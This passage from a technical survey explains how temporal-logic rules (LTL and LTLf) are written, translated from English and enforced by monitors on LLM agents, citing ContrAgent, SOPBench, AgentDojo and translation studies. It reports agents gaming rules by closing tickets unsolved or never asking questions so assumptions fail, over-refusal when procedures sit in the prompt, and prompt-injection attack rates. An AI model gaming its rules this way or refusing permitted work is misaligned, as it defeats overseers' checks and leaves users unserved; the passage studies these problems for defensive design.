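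The automaton stays this small only because one closing counts for every open ticket. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which studies changes to temporal rules while a system is running, treats every trigger as a separate obligation, even when the response periods overlap. If each ticket needs its own closing, the automaton's states have to record which of the tickets from the last k steps are still open. With at most one new ticket per step, that can take 2ᵏ states plus "broken", which is 9 states instead of 5 for k = 3, and 1,025 instead of 12 for k = 10. A program would normally keep a list of open tickets and their deadlines instead.

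The list should also record which version of the rule applies to each ticket. If the company shortened the deadline from three steps to one when a ticket had already been open for two, the agent would be in breach of the new rule before it had any chance to comply. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* avoids this by judging each obligation under the version in force when it arose.

Someone has to choose how long a deadline should be. If it is too short, the agent will break the rule on difficult cases that it would have resolved, or close them too early, and if it is too long, the warning will come too late to be useful. A deadline in steps is also a poor substitute for one in minutes, since three tool calls can take a second or an hour.

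The labelling function can supply the time. *ProbGuard* (2025), a system that estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, uses a rule against leaving the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The rule is written in a branching-time logic, but its LTL counterpart is

G ¬(stove_on ∧ ¬in_kitchen ∧ elapsed ≥ T),

where "elapsed ≥ T" is an ordinary proposition that becomes true after a set time. This rule never requires the agent to turn the stove off. It only forbids leaving it unattended for too long, which is probably closer to what a homeowner wants.

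Monitoring software can detect every missed deadline but cannot always prevent one. If the deadline is counted in the agent's actions, the software can refuse every action except closing the ticket once the countdown reaches "1 left". If the deadline is in minutes, time runs out no matter which actions the software refuses.

### Judging the rule when the run ends

LTLf, the logic for finite traces, treats the end of the run as the deadline, so G(open → F closed) requires a closing at or after every opening and by the end of the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that this pattern keeps a useful meaning on finite traces, whereas some others don't. On an endless trace, G F closed requires the agent to close tickets again and again. On a finite trace, it requires only that the agent close a ticket at the last step, because no later step can satisfy F. The formula F G closed, which on an endless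 trace means "closed at every step from some point on", reduces to the same condition.

The automaton for the ticket rule keeps its two states and accepts a finite trace that ends in "clear". The software can therefore refuse to let the agent finish while it is in "owing", as the Safety Chip does. With a past-time operator, this becomes a conditional rule:

G(done → ¬(¬closed S (open ∧ ¬closed))).

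The part with S is true when the agent has opened a ticket and has not closed any ticket at that step or since. The rule, like every rule of this form, is a safety property.

An agent can satisfy this rule without doing what the company wants. It can close the ticket immediately and leave the customer's problem unsolved, as in {open} {closed, done}. A second rule, such as G(closed → (resolved ∨ escalated)), prevents this if the labelling function can detect whether the agent resolved the problem or passed it to a person. The agent can also leave the ticket open indefinitely without breaking the rule, as long as it never proposes "done". A limit on the length of the run prevents endless delay, but if the ticket is still open when the run reaches the limit, someone else has to close it.

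Whether an agent passes a task also depends on where the trace ends. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot works with household devices, uses finite-trace formulas and scores most tasks when the agent stops. It scores the smoke-alarm and water-leak tasks at a fixed later time, because the danger keeps developing. For example, an agent that stops while a pan is still heating fails once the pan catches fire.

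A resident's ordinary cooking can set off the same smoke alarm. In that case *HomeLoop* counts switching off the stove as a failure, so an obligation based on the alarm alone would be wrong.

#### Why "next" needs a weak form

In LTLf, as the reef rule showed, X φ is always false at the last step. This causes more trouble for two of the rules that define logged_in:

- G(logged_in → X logged_in)
- G(¬logged_in → X(logged_in → auth))

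At the last step, logged_in is either true or false. In both cases, one of the rules requires something to hold at the next step, which does not exist, so no finite trace can satisfy both rules.

Replacing X with a weak next operator, X_w, makes both rules work as intended. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) defines X_w φ as ¬X ¬φ. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) gives an equivalent definition, in which the formula is true if φ holds at the next step or the trace has ended. A tool that simplifies formulas can rewrite ¬X φ as X ¬φ in ordinary LTL, but on finite traces the correct result is X_w ¬φ.

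For a deadline, either form can be right. With the ordinary X, the three-step ticket rule requires the agent to close the ticket within three steps or before the run ends, whichever comes first. The weak version,

G(open → (closed ∨ X_w(closed ∨ X_w(closed ∨ X_w closed)))),

excuses the agent if the run ends before the deadline. The strict version suits tickets, since nobody will close them after the run. The weak version suits a recording that someone cut off for unrelated reasons.

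Some researchers apply the lenient reading to "eventually" as well. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) accepts a finite trace without p as satisfying F p, because the trace could have continued until p held, so a run that ends with an open ticket passes. An "eventually" rule is therefore worth testing on such a run before moving it between tools.

### Making the promise conditional

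Sometimes the agent cannot close a ticket without help, for example if it needs information from the customer. It would be unfair to blame the agent when the customer never replies, so developers often write the requirement as an assumption about the environment followed by a guarantee from the agent. Let ask mean that the agent asks the customer a question, and reply that the customer answers. Two possible versions are:

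- G F reply → G(open → F closed)
- G(ask → F reply) → G(open → F closed)

Suppose the agent opens a ticket and then does nothing. The customer has no question to answer and never replies. The assumption G F reply is then false, so the first formula is true and the agent complies by doing nothing. Under the second formula, the agent has broken the rule, because the assumption G(ask → F reply) still holds when the agent asks nothing.

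*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this loophole in robot controllers that software generates from formulas. Each controller must reach its goal again and again, assuming that the robot's attempts at an action sometimes succeed. If the controller can stop the environment from meeting that assumption, it no longer has to reach the goal.

The assumption G F(pending → X completed) requires that, infinitely often, either nothing is pending or the action completes at the next step. A controller that keeps withdrawing its attempts therefore satisfies the formula even if no action ever completes, though the formula is easy to misread as "every pending action eventually completes". In one of the paper's designs, only a successful outcome clears the pending mark, so the controller has to keep retrying.

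The loophole for the customer-service agent returns on finite traces. If the agent opens a ticket, asks a question and immediately ends the run, the customer has no time to reply. The assumption G(ask → F reply) is then false, so the agent is excused.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) requires an agent to complete each action the user has approved within a fixed horizon, provided the action is still authorised and feasible and its conditions still hold. An auditor can establish feasibility by running the action separately in the environment's own software, so an agent cannot excuse itself by never trying. Refusals work as ordinary safety rules. If the agent causes an effect that the user refused, it has broken the rule even if it later reverses the effect.

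Assumptions make the requirement fairer but no easier to monitor. No finite part of an endless trace can show whether either of the two conditional formulas above holds, so they still need a deadline or a check at the end of the run.

### Open obligations in ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) combines assumptions with finite traces. Its system, ContrAgent, checks an agent's tool calls against a library of contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee written in LTLf. A language model helps write the contracts and people inspect them, but the checking itself uses no model.

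ContrAgent separates permanent verdicts from those that would apply if the session ended now. For example, suppose a contract has the guarantee G(open → F closed) and the assumption "true". When the agent opens a ticket, the guarantee is currently violated, but closing the ticket later can still repair it, so the contract's status is "active". Before the session ends, ContrAgent lists the unmet obligations and prompts the agent to meet them. If the ticket is still open when the session ends, the status becomes "fail". Xiao and colleagues prove that, when the assumption holds, checks during and after the run agree for safety guarantees. A breach of an "eventually" guarantee can be detected only when the run ends.

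With contracts of this kind, an agent can still avoid a "fail" result by never asking its question. ContrAgent allows assumptions to refer only to the environment, so a contract could assume F reply but not G(ask → F reply). If the agent never asked and the customer never replied, the assumption would fail and the contract would end as "idle" instead of "fail".

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks but did not report separate results for "eventually" rules. The four rules they use to illustrate its range are all safety properties, such as "refund only after a policy check" and "at most two transfers". The results are therefore evidence for checking order and limits outside the model, but they do not show how often an agent meets its remaining obligations after a reminder.

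The main test of live enforcement used SOPBench, in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures in seven domains. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model), was given 40 tasks per domain. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Setting | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
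|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With the prompt or the second model, the agent was safer mainly because it refused too much. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate dropped to 68%. Newer models may follow long procedures in a prompt better than either of these models.

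On AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the output of tools, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. The share of ordinary tasks completed barely changed, from 72.6% to 71.8%. The test replayed recorded runs up to the first blocked call, so it does not show how the agent would have reacted to the block. ContrAgent also took its lists of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed system would not have. A version with rules learned from the attacks reduced the success rate to 0.79%, but it was tested on the same attacks.

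On the other two benchmarks, ContrAgent judged finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agents behaving safely or unsafely, 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe, and it found 87% of the unsafe ones. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it always broke at least one procedural rule in doing so. Most of that gap came from a single rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts without breaking any of the other rules on 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecom tasks.

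## Turning a written requirement into propositions and a checked formula

Most of the rules so far came with a formula, or with an English sentence clear enough to suggest one. Company policies are often less clear. A manager might write this for the customer-service agent:

*Don't cancel an order until the customer has confirmed, and email them afterwards.*

To turn a written requirement into a rule that a monitor can apply, a developer has to split it into single requirements, choose propositions, decide how software will determine whether each proposition is true, translate each requirement into a formula, and check that the formula means what was intended. A mistake at any step produces the wrong rule, which the monitor will still enforce.

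### Splitting the sentence

The sentence contains two requirements:

1. The agent does not cancel an order until the customer has confirmed.
2. After the agent cancels an order, it emails the customer.

This split involves a choice, because "afterwards" could also mean after the customer confirms. Under that reading, if the customer confirms but the agent can't cancel the order because it has already shipped, the agent still has to send an email. Only the manager can say which reading is right.

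Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, give a similar example from robotics. A robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. If F delivery stands for the formula that describes the delivery, the sentence has two possible translations:

- (¬region_5 U street_4) ∧ F delivery
- ¬region_5 U (street_4 ∧ F delivery)

The first allows the robot to deliver the pass before it reaches street 4. The second requires the whole delivery to follow a visit to street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues accept that the English allows both readings, but their test counts only the first as correct. Some errors counted in any accuracy figure may therefore be reasonable readings that the test's designers did not choose.

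### Choosing propositions

The manager's word "cancel" needs two propositions. To prevent an unconfirmed cancellation, a monitor has to check the agent's call to the cancellation tool before the call runs. The email should follow only a cancellation that succeeded, since otherwise the agent would write to customers whose orders are still on their way. The two requirements together need four propositions:

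- cancel: the agent calls the cancellation tool
- cancelled: the order system reports that the cancellation succeeded
- confirm: the customer agrees to the cancellation
- email: the agent sends the customer a message about the cancellation

Propositions that are too coarse let bad runs through. Sundarsingh and colleagues translate "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" as

F(p_red_box ∧ F(storage ∧ pd)),

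where p_red_box is true when the robot picks up the red box, and pd is true when it puts down whatever it is carrying. A robot could drop the box in a corridor, carry a chair into storage and put the chair down there, and it would satisfy this formula. A proposition for putting down the red box in particular would prevent this, but then each object needs its own proposition and its own detector.

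A proposition can also hide a rule about time. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) deliberately included an action called "avoid" in a search-and-rescue test, because "avoid" in English usually means "never". Using avoid(gas_leak) as a proposition requires defining what it means to avoid a leak at a single step. It is usually clearer to define near(gas_leak) and express "never" with the formula G ¬near(gas_leak).

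The developer then has to decide what determines whether each proposition is true.

| Source of the label | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | The agent calls the cancellation tool | A script cancels the order without using the tool |
| State of a database or simulator | The order system lists the order as cancelled | The database updates late, or a real robot lacks facts that the simulator supplied |
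| Perception model | A camera shows that the stove is on | Steam hides the burner |
| Language model | The customer's message agrees to the cancellation | The model takes "sure, but what does it cost?" as agreement |

Where possible, it helps to change the system so that a more reliable source supplies the label. If the customer confirms by pressing a button, the log records the confirmation and no model has to interpret a message. Proposition names also have to match exactly between the formula and the labelling function, as the misspelling of "pickaxe" in one of LogicGuard's rules showed.

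### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a language model labels whether the proposition "confirm" is true at each step, and is wrong on 1% of steps, independently of its other mistakes. Over a 50-step run, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With three propositions of this kind, it rises to about 78%. To keep the probability to 1% for a single proposition, the model could be wrong on only about one step in 5,000.

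The form of the rule determines which wrong labels change the verdict. For the same-step rule G(cancel → refundable), the label for "refundable" affects the verdict only at steps where the agent cancels. If the agent cancels once, the verdict has a 1% chance of being wrong because of that label.

The rule ¬cancel W confirm is much more fragile, because a single false "confirm" allows cancellations for the rest of the run. If the customer never confirms and the agent tries to cancel after 50 steps, the monitor lets the call through with probability about 39%. The opposite mistake does less harm, because the labeller misses a single real confirmation with probability 1%, and the agent then only has to ask again.

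For a rule like this, the labeller should therefore miss some real confirmations rather than report false ones. Suppose stricter instructions reduce false confirmations to 0.1% of steps but make the model miss 10% of real ones. The probability of letting an unconfirmed cancellation through after 50 steps falls from 39% to about 5%, but the agent has to ask one customer in ten to confirm again.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. A model that takes "sure, but what does it cost?" as agreement will probably make that mistake whenever a customer writes it. Such errors affect fewer runs than calculated, but they recur in the same kind of conversation. Asking the same model twice will not remove them.

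### Translating a requirement into a formula

Many translation systems work in three stages. They first "lift" the sentence by replacing each phrase that states a fact with a placeholder, so that the first requirement becomes "not prop_1 until prop_2". They then translate the lifted sentence into a formula. Finally, they "ground" each placeholder by matching it to a proposition that the labelling function can evaluate.

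English and colleagues tested these stages separately on artificial commands about a warehouse, search and rescue, and traffic lights. A fine-tuned model called NL2TL made no translation errors when given correctly lifted sentences, but the sentences came from only 43 templates, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

Grounding was much harder. In the warehouse, a system had to match "long chair" to the bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" to the wine glass. The best setup grounded every proposition correctly in 69% of search-and-rescue sentences, 51% of traffic-light sentences and 13% of warehouse sentences. The test used small language models from 2025 or earlier.

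English and colleagues report that NL2TL, combined with the best lifting and grounding methods, produced a correct final formula for 46% to 60% of sentences. The 46% is for the warehouse, where far fewer sentences were grounded correctly. These figures are probably too high, because they are almost identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on one good and one bad example run, and a wrong formula can pass that test. On the same three sets of commands, *GinSign* (2025) found that Lang2LTL, another translation system, always got the logical structure right but produced a correctly grounded formula only 39% to 74% of the time.

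Grounding is easy for the cancellation policy because the developer has just defined the four propositions. It is difficult when the person giving instructions has never seen the list of propositions, as with a robot that takes spoken commands.

#### Templates and direct prompting

A template system chooses a formula pattern from a fixed list and fills in the propositions. Its output is always well formed, but it can't express a requirement that fits none of its patterns. NL2LTL uses a language model to choose the pattern. With GPT-4.1-mini, it correctly translated 37% to 42% of the lifted sentences from English et al.

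The simplest alternative is to ask a language model for the formula directly. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested this on 897 randomly generated formulas of widely varying complexity and rewritten versions of many of them. Fixed rules turned each formula into English, and three language models paraphrased the result, giving 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. They counted an answer as correct if Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, found it equivalent to the original formula.

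| Model | Without examples in the prompt | With a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

These sentences used placeholders. When they described a robot moving between coloured regions instead, Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 48.4% of the time.

Accuracy fell as the formulas became more deeply nested and their automata grew, while the length of the English sentence had much less effect. Some formulas had as many as 80 operators and propositions, so the overall figures may understate accuracy on short policy rules. However, on the smaller set of templates from English and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 76.2% with examples.

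Some of the errors were in the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points. Language models evidently have difficulty rewording a temporal requirement without changing its meaning.

The study also built robot controllers from the formulas. The software found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements it supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. Translation was the weakest part of the process.

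*LTLGuard* (2026) improves smaller models without further training by restricting their output to the grammar of LTL and adding similar solved examples to the prompt. With Mistral-7B, this raised the share of correct formulas from 7.1% to 40.0%.

#### Editing partial translations

The system nl2spec shows the user which part of the formula comes from which phrase. The user can edit or delete these partial translations, or add new ones, before the model writes the complete formula. For the cancellation rule, it might show "until the customer has confirmed" next to ¬cancel U confirm, and a user who knows LTL could then replace the strong until with the weak one.

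Sundarsingh and colleagues measured nl2spec's accuracy at 73.2% on 182 robot tasks. They disabled user edits for a fair comparison with other systems, so this figure doesn't measure how much the interaction helps. Users of nl2spec must also review every sentence, including the easy ones.

#### Voting among equivalent formulas

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses voting instead of a human reviewer. A language model rewrites the command in 20 ways, and a fine-tuned model produces ten formulas for each version. Spot groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, and the system takes a formula from the largest group. Without this grouping, a correct meaning could lose the vote because its votes were split among formulas that express it differently.

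Voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on robot arm commands. Wu and colleagues trained the model on formulas from the same kind of generator, so accuracy would probably be lower on a policy in a new domain.

Voting corrects random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If a model interprets a sentence as intended in 80% of independent attempts, the majority of three attempts is right about 90% of the time. If the model does so in only 20% of attempts, the majority is right about 10% of the time. A model that usually reads "until" in the cancellation rule as the strong operator would almost always choose the wrong formula after 200 votes. A close vote between two readings suggests that the sentence is ambiguous, and a developer could show both to the manager instead of taking the winner.

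#### Asking for help when unsure

ConformalNL2LTL, a system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it samples ten answers from a language model and keeps those that appear often enough. If several remain, it asks a second model the same question and keeps only the answers that both models support. It asks the user to choose only if more than one answer is still left.

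The threshold for "often enough" comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. It uses 200 examples with known formulas:

1. For each example, find the lowest frequency that either model gave the correct answer at any point, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that at some point a model rarely gave the correct answer.
2. Sort the 200 scores. For a target accuracy of 95%, take the 191st smallest, because 201 × 0.95 rounds up to 191. Call it q.
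3. For new sentences, keep every answer whose frequency is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, this means every answer that appears in at least three of the ten samples.

The system correctly translated 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% of robot tasks when the targets were 95%, 97% and 99%, respectively. It asked the user for help with none of the formulas at the lowest target and with 4% at the highest. Without the second model, it needed help with 30% to 36.5% of formulas. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both now old.

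The guarantee applies only to new sentences of the same kind as the 200 examples. When Sundarsingh and colleagues switched to other kinds of task, such as answering people's questions, accuracy was 84.5%, below the 99% target. The guarantee also assumes that the user always chooses correctly when the system asks. A manager who doesn't know LTL could easily choose the wrong operator for a half-finished formula.

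The table summarises the results for the different methods. The test sets differ so much that the figures do not rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Correct formulas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates (NL2LTL) | Lifted sentences in three domains | 37–42% | English and colleagues |
| Direct prompting (Claude Opus 4.7) | Random formulas with placeholders | 68–69% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Direct prompting (Claude Opus 4.7) | Robot navigation | 48% | Bayat and colleagues |
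| nl2spec without user edits | Robot tasks | 73% | Sundarsingh and colleagues |
| Voting (SELP) | Drone and robot-arm commands | 95–98% | Wu and colleagues |
| Asking for help (ConformalNL2LTL) | Robot tasks like the examples | 94–99% | Sundarsingh and colleagues |
| Asking for help (ConformalNL2LTL) | Other kinds of task | 80–85% | Sundarsingh and colleagues |

Other researchers translate English into PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem by its starting state, available actions and goal. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations were correct. PDDL files describe a whole problem instead of a single rule, so this figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of LTL translation.

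### Testing what the formula means

Software can reject a formula without knowing what the author meant if the formula is malformed, if no run satisfies it, or if every run satisfies it. These checks catch few of the mistakes that matter. In the tests reported in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the system's formulas passed all three checks, but only 27.8% had the right meaning, so at least 58% passed the checks but had the wrong meaning.

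The checks are easy to get wrong. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) describe the test in *CoT-TL* as accepting a formula only if no run satisfies its negation. Taken literally, this would accept only formulas that are true of every run, and such formulas forbid nothing. They probably meant to check that some run satisfies the formula itself.

#### Example runs

To find out whether a formula has the right meaning, a developer can show the author short runs and ask which ones are acceptable. There are at least four candidates for the first requirement:

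- A: ¬cancel U confirm
- B: ¬cancel W confirm
- C: G(cancel → Y(¬cancel S confirm))
- D: G(cancel → Y(¬cancelled S confirm))

C requires a new confirmation after every attempt to cancel, while D requires one only after a successful attempt. In the runs below, a successful attempt makes cancel and cancelled true at the same step, and every step after the last one shown is empty.

| What happens | Trace | A | B | C | D |
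|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms and the agent cancels | {confirm} {cancel, cancelled} | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| The agent cancels before the customer confirms | {cancel, cancelled} {confirm} | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| The customer decides to keep the order | {} | rejected | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| The customer confirms once and the agent cancels two orders | {confirm} {cancel, cancelled} {cancel, cancelled} | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
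| The tool fails and the agent tries again | {confirm} {cancel} {cancel, cancelled} | accepted | accepted | rejected | accepted |

All four formulas pass on the first two runs, which are the obvious ones to try, so the other runs matter more. If the manager wants to allow the third and fifth runs but not the fourth, only D is right. The fifth run also shows why it was useful to separate cancel from cancelled.

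The second requirement becomes G(cancelled → F email), where the email must be sent by the end of the run. As with the ticket rule, one email can satisfy the formula for two cancellations, so the manager should decide whether that is acceptable.

Published examples can fail this kind of test too. Manas and colleagues translate an instruction to move to the purple room before moving to the red room as

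F(purple_room ∧ F red_room).

A drone that visits the red room, then the purple room, then the red room again satisfies this formula. If "before" means that the drone must stay out of the red room until it has visited the purple one, the formula must also include ¬red_room W purple_room.

#### Testing equivalence with automata

Software can find informative runs by comparing two candidate formulas, φ and ψ. The formulas are equivalent when no run satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. The software builds a Büchi automaton for each of these conjunctions and searches it for an accepting run. Any run it finds satisfies one formula but not the other.

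For candidates A and B, every run that satisfies A also satisfies B, so only B ∧ ¬A can have a solution. This combination simplifies to

G ¬cancel ∧ G ¬confirm.

The only disagreement is about runs where the customer never confirms and the agent never cancels, as in the third row of the table. The developer can describe such a run to the manager without mentioning "until".

When the software compares B and D, it may return a run in which confirm and cancel are both true at the first step. B accepts this run and D rejects it, but the run can't occur if each step records either a message or a tool call. Adding G ¬(confirm ∧ cancel) to the search excludes such runs.

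Benchmarks use equivalence tests to compare an answer with a known correct formula. A company writing a new policy has no such formula, so it needs at least two candidate formulas to compare, for example from two developers who work independently. If both misread the policy in the same way, the test will not detect the error.

#### Paraphrasing the formula in English

Another option is to translate the formula back into English and ask the requirement's author to confirm it. Bayat and colleagues translate with fixed rules and ask the user to approve the result before their software builds a controller. Fixed rules are safer than a language model, which might describe what the author probably wanted instead of what the formula means.

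Translating the formula back into English can reintroduce the ambiguity. The rules turn φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds", so they would turn Candidate A into something like "the agent does not cancel until the customer confirms". That is almost exactly what the manager wrote, so the manager would approve the wrong formula. A more explicit version would be "the customer must confirm at some point, and the agent must not cancel before then". Bayat and colleagues have not yet tested how often users notice a wrong formula.

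#### Why people misread formulas

The study by Greenman and colleagues explains why neither paraphrases nor expert review are enough. As well as asking people to write and read formulas, they asked them whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The errors fell into recurring types:

- Weak until: people read "until" as its weak form, as nine of the 11 students who reasoned aloud did when they put formulas into English.
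- Exclusive until: people think that x has to become false when y becomes true.
- Missing "always" or "eventually": people not only leave out G or F when they write, but also read a formula without one as if it were there.
- Wrong step: people apply part of a formula to the wrong moment, for example by counting one X too many or too few.
- Eager "eventually": people think that F G red requires red to stay on from the first time it comes on, although the formula allows red to flicker before it stays on.

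Some of the trouble came from ambiguous English. Greenman and colleagues expected participants to translate "Blue will turn on" as F blue, which is true even if the light is already on. Some participants instead required the light to be off first, and the researchers recorded this as a reasonable alternative.

Experts make these mistakes too. The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The paper itself seems to contain an error where it describes G(red) U ¬red as impossible to satisfy. The formula is true whenever red is off at the first step, because "until" requires nothing of its left side if its right side is already true.

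Judging traces was probably the easiest of the three tasks. Signs of a misconception appeared in 82 of 728 answers, or about 11%, which is below the error rates for both reading and writing formulas, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed between tasks. A manager who looks at example runs has an even easier job, because the software works out which runs the formula accepts and the manager only has to say which ones are acceptable.

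### Comparing a task with fixed safety rules

A faithful translation can still allow something unsafe if the user asked for it. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a system that checks each new task formula against a fixed set of safety formulas. The check is a language inclusion test. A task formula φ passes for a safety formula ψ if every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, which means that no run satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. If the test finds such a run, one language model explains the problem and another rewrites the task formula. This repeats until the formula passes or the system reaches a limit.

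Li and colleagues tried this on 300 sets of driving directions. The fine-tuned model translated 93.6% of them correctly, but 98% of its first formulas failed the safety test. All the first formulas from GPT-4 and nl2spec failed too. After the repair loop, the reported failure rate was 0%.

The initial failure rate was high because inclusion requires the task formula to guarantee the safety rule by itself, which ordinary task descriptions don't do, so a task can fail without being dangerous. For example, the task "cancel this order" is F cancel, which fails the test against ¬cancel W confirm because it allows a run in which the agent cancels without a confirmation. The agent can still satisfy both formulas by getting a confirmation and then canceling.

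Joining the formulas with "and", as the Safety Chip does with its constraints, is simpler. The combined formula F cancel ∧ (¬cancel W confirm) passes the inclusion test automatically. A separate check for whether any run satisfies the combined formula then finds real conflicts, such as the one between F cancel and G ¬cancel. Joining the formulas leaves the user's request intact, whereas AutoSafeLTL may change the route. Li and colleagues say they put safety ahead of faithfulness to the request.

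The example they print also raises doubts about the 0% figure. Their safety rule requires the journey to begin with driving straight or turning right. To meet it, the system added this to the task formula:

G(location_start → (F str_200m ∨ G ¬str_200m)).

The part after the arrow is true of every run, because the car either drives the 200 metres at some point or never does, so the addition requires nothing. The rest of the printed formula doesn't make the car drive either, so a run in which the car never goes straight or turns satisfies the whole formula and breaks the safety rule. The safety rule also uses the name right_turn where the task formula uses right_turn_Maple_St, and LTL treats these as unrelated propositions. One example cannot show what happened in the other cases, but under the standard definition of inclusion this formula should have failed.

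### Whether the requirement was the right one

All these tests compare a formula with another formula, an example run, a paraphrase or a fixed safety rule. None of them can show that the company should have made the rule that the formula translates.

Suppose the manager approves candidate D after looking at all five runs, and a month later someone places an order with a stolen card. The company wants to cancel the order at once, but the monitor blocks the agent because the customer has not confirmed, and the thief will never do so. The propositions, labels and formula are all correct, but the manager had not thought about fraud, and only someone who had could have supplied an example run that included it.

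## Enforcing the formula while the agent acts

Once the manager has approved a formula, software can check each action against it before the action takes effect. The software sits between the agent and its tools, so every call passes through it. The Safety Chip, Agent-C and ContrAgent all work this way. Such systems differ in how they handle a forbidden action and how far ahead they check.

### The enforcement loop

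The loop has five steps:

1. The labelling function records which propositions were true at the last step, including the outcome of the last action.
2. The automaton reads this label and changes state.
3. The agent proposes an action, and the software works out which propositions would be true if the action ran.
4. The software tests whether that label would take the automaton to a state it must avoid.
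5. If the action passes, it runs. Otherwise the software intervenes.

Under the cancellation rule G(cancel → Y(¬cancelled S confirm)), each successful cancellation needs a new confirmation. When the customer confirms, the automaton moves to a state that permits a cancellation. The agent proposes one, and the software allows it. If the tool fails, the label is {cancel} and the automaton stays in that state, so the agent may try again. If the second attempt succeeds, the label is {cancel, cancelled} and the automaton returns to its starting state, so the software would block a third attempt.

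In this example, the software can determine before the call runs that "cancel" will be true, but it can determine whether "cancelled" is true only afterwards. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes action propositions from observation propositions. A rule about an outcome is harder to enforce in advance. If only the cancellation tool's reply shows that an order has already shipped, the software cannot stop the agent from trying to cancel shipped orders. To do that, it needs the order's status from an earlier lookup.

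### Ways to intervene

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) let whoever writes a rule choose what happens when the agent triggers it. The software can stop the agent, ask the user, prompt the language model to re-examine its plan, or run a different action. In their example, the agent pauses any transfer to someone outside the user's family until the user approves. AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions in their tests and added only milliseconds of delay.

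| Intervention | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | Only a monitor | The task stays unfinished, and so do open obligations |
| Ask a person | Someone available who understands the action | Delay, and a risk that people approve out of habit |
| Mask forbidden actions | A list of every action available at this step | A test of every action at every step |
| Replace the action | A method for choosing a permitted substitute | The agent's plan may no longer fit the situation |
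| Explain and ask again | An agent that can use the explanation | Extra model calls, which may produce no better proposal |
| Constrain token generation | Access to the model's next-token probabilities | Separate engineering for each model and tool-call format |

Masking suits a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses among a dozen moves, but it is impractical for an agent that writes emails, because nobody can list every possible email. Replacement suits a robot that must act many times a second and cannot wait for a language model to generate another action. It is riskier for an agent that handles money, because nobody asked for the substituted payment. Halting is a sensible default for an office agent but could be the most dangerous choice for a drone in flight.

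Asking the agent for another proposal is natural with language models, and the Safety Chip relies on it. This method needs a limit on the number of attempts and a default for when the agent reaches the limit. At the limit, Agent-C drops the call and returns an error, whereas some systems let the last proposal through.

### Why testing one step ahead is not enough

An action can be legal and still lead to a situation in which every further action breaks a rule. Suppose the underwater robot must leave any reef at the next step and must never enter a shipping lane:

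G(coral → X ¬coral) ∧ G ¬lane.

The robot moves among five places, and the trace has one step for each move.

| Place | Action | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| dock | go to the bay | bay |
| dock | go to the bend | bend |
| bay | return | dock |
| bend | return | dock in calm water, channel in a strong current |
| bend | go on | channel |
| channel | follow the current | reef |
| reef | stay | reef, which breaks the first rule |
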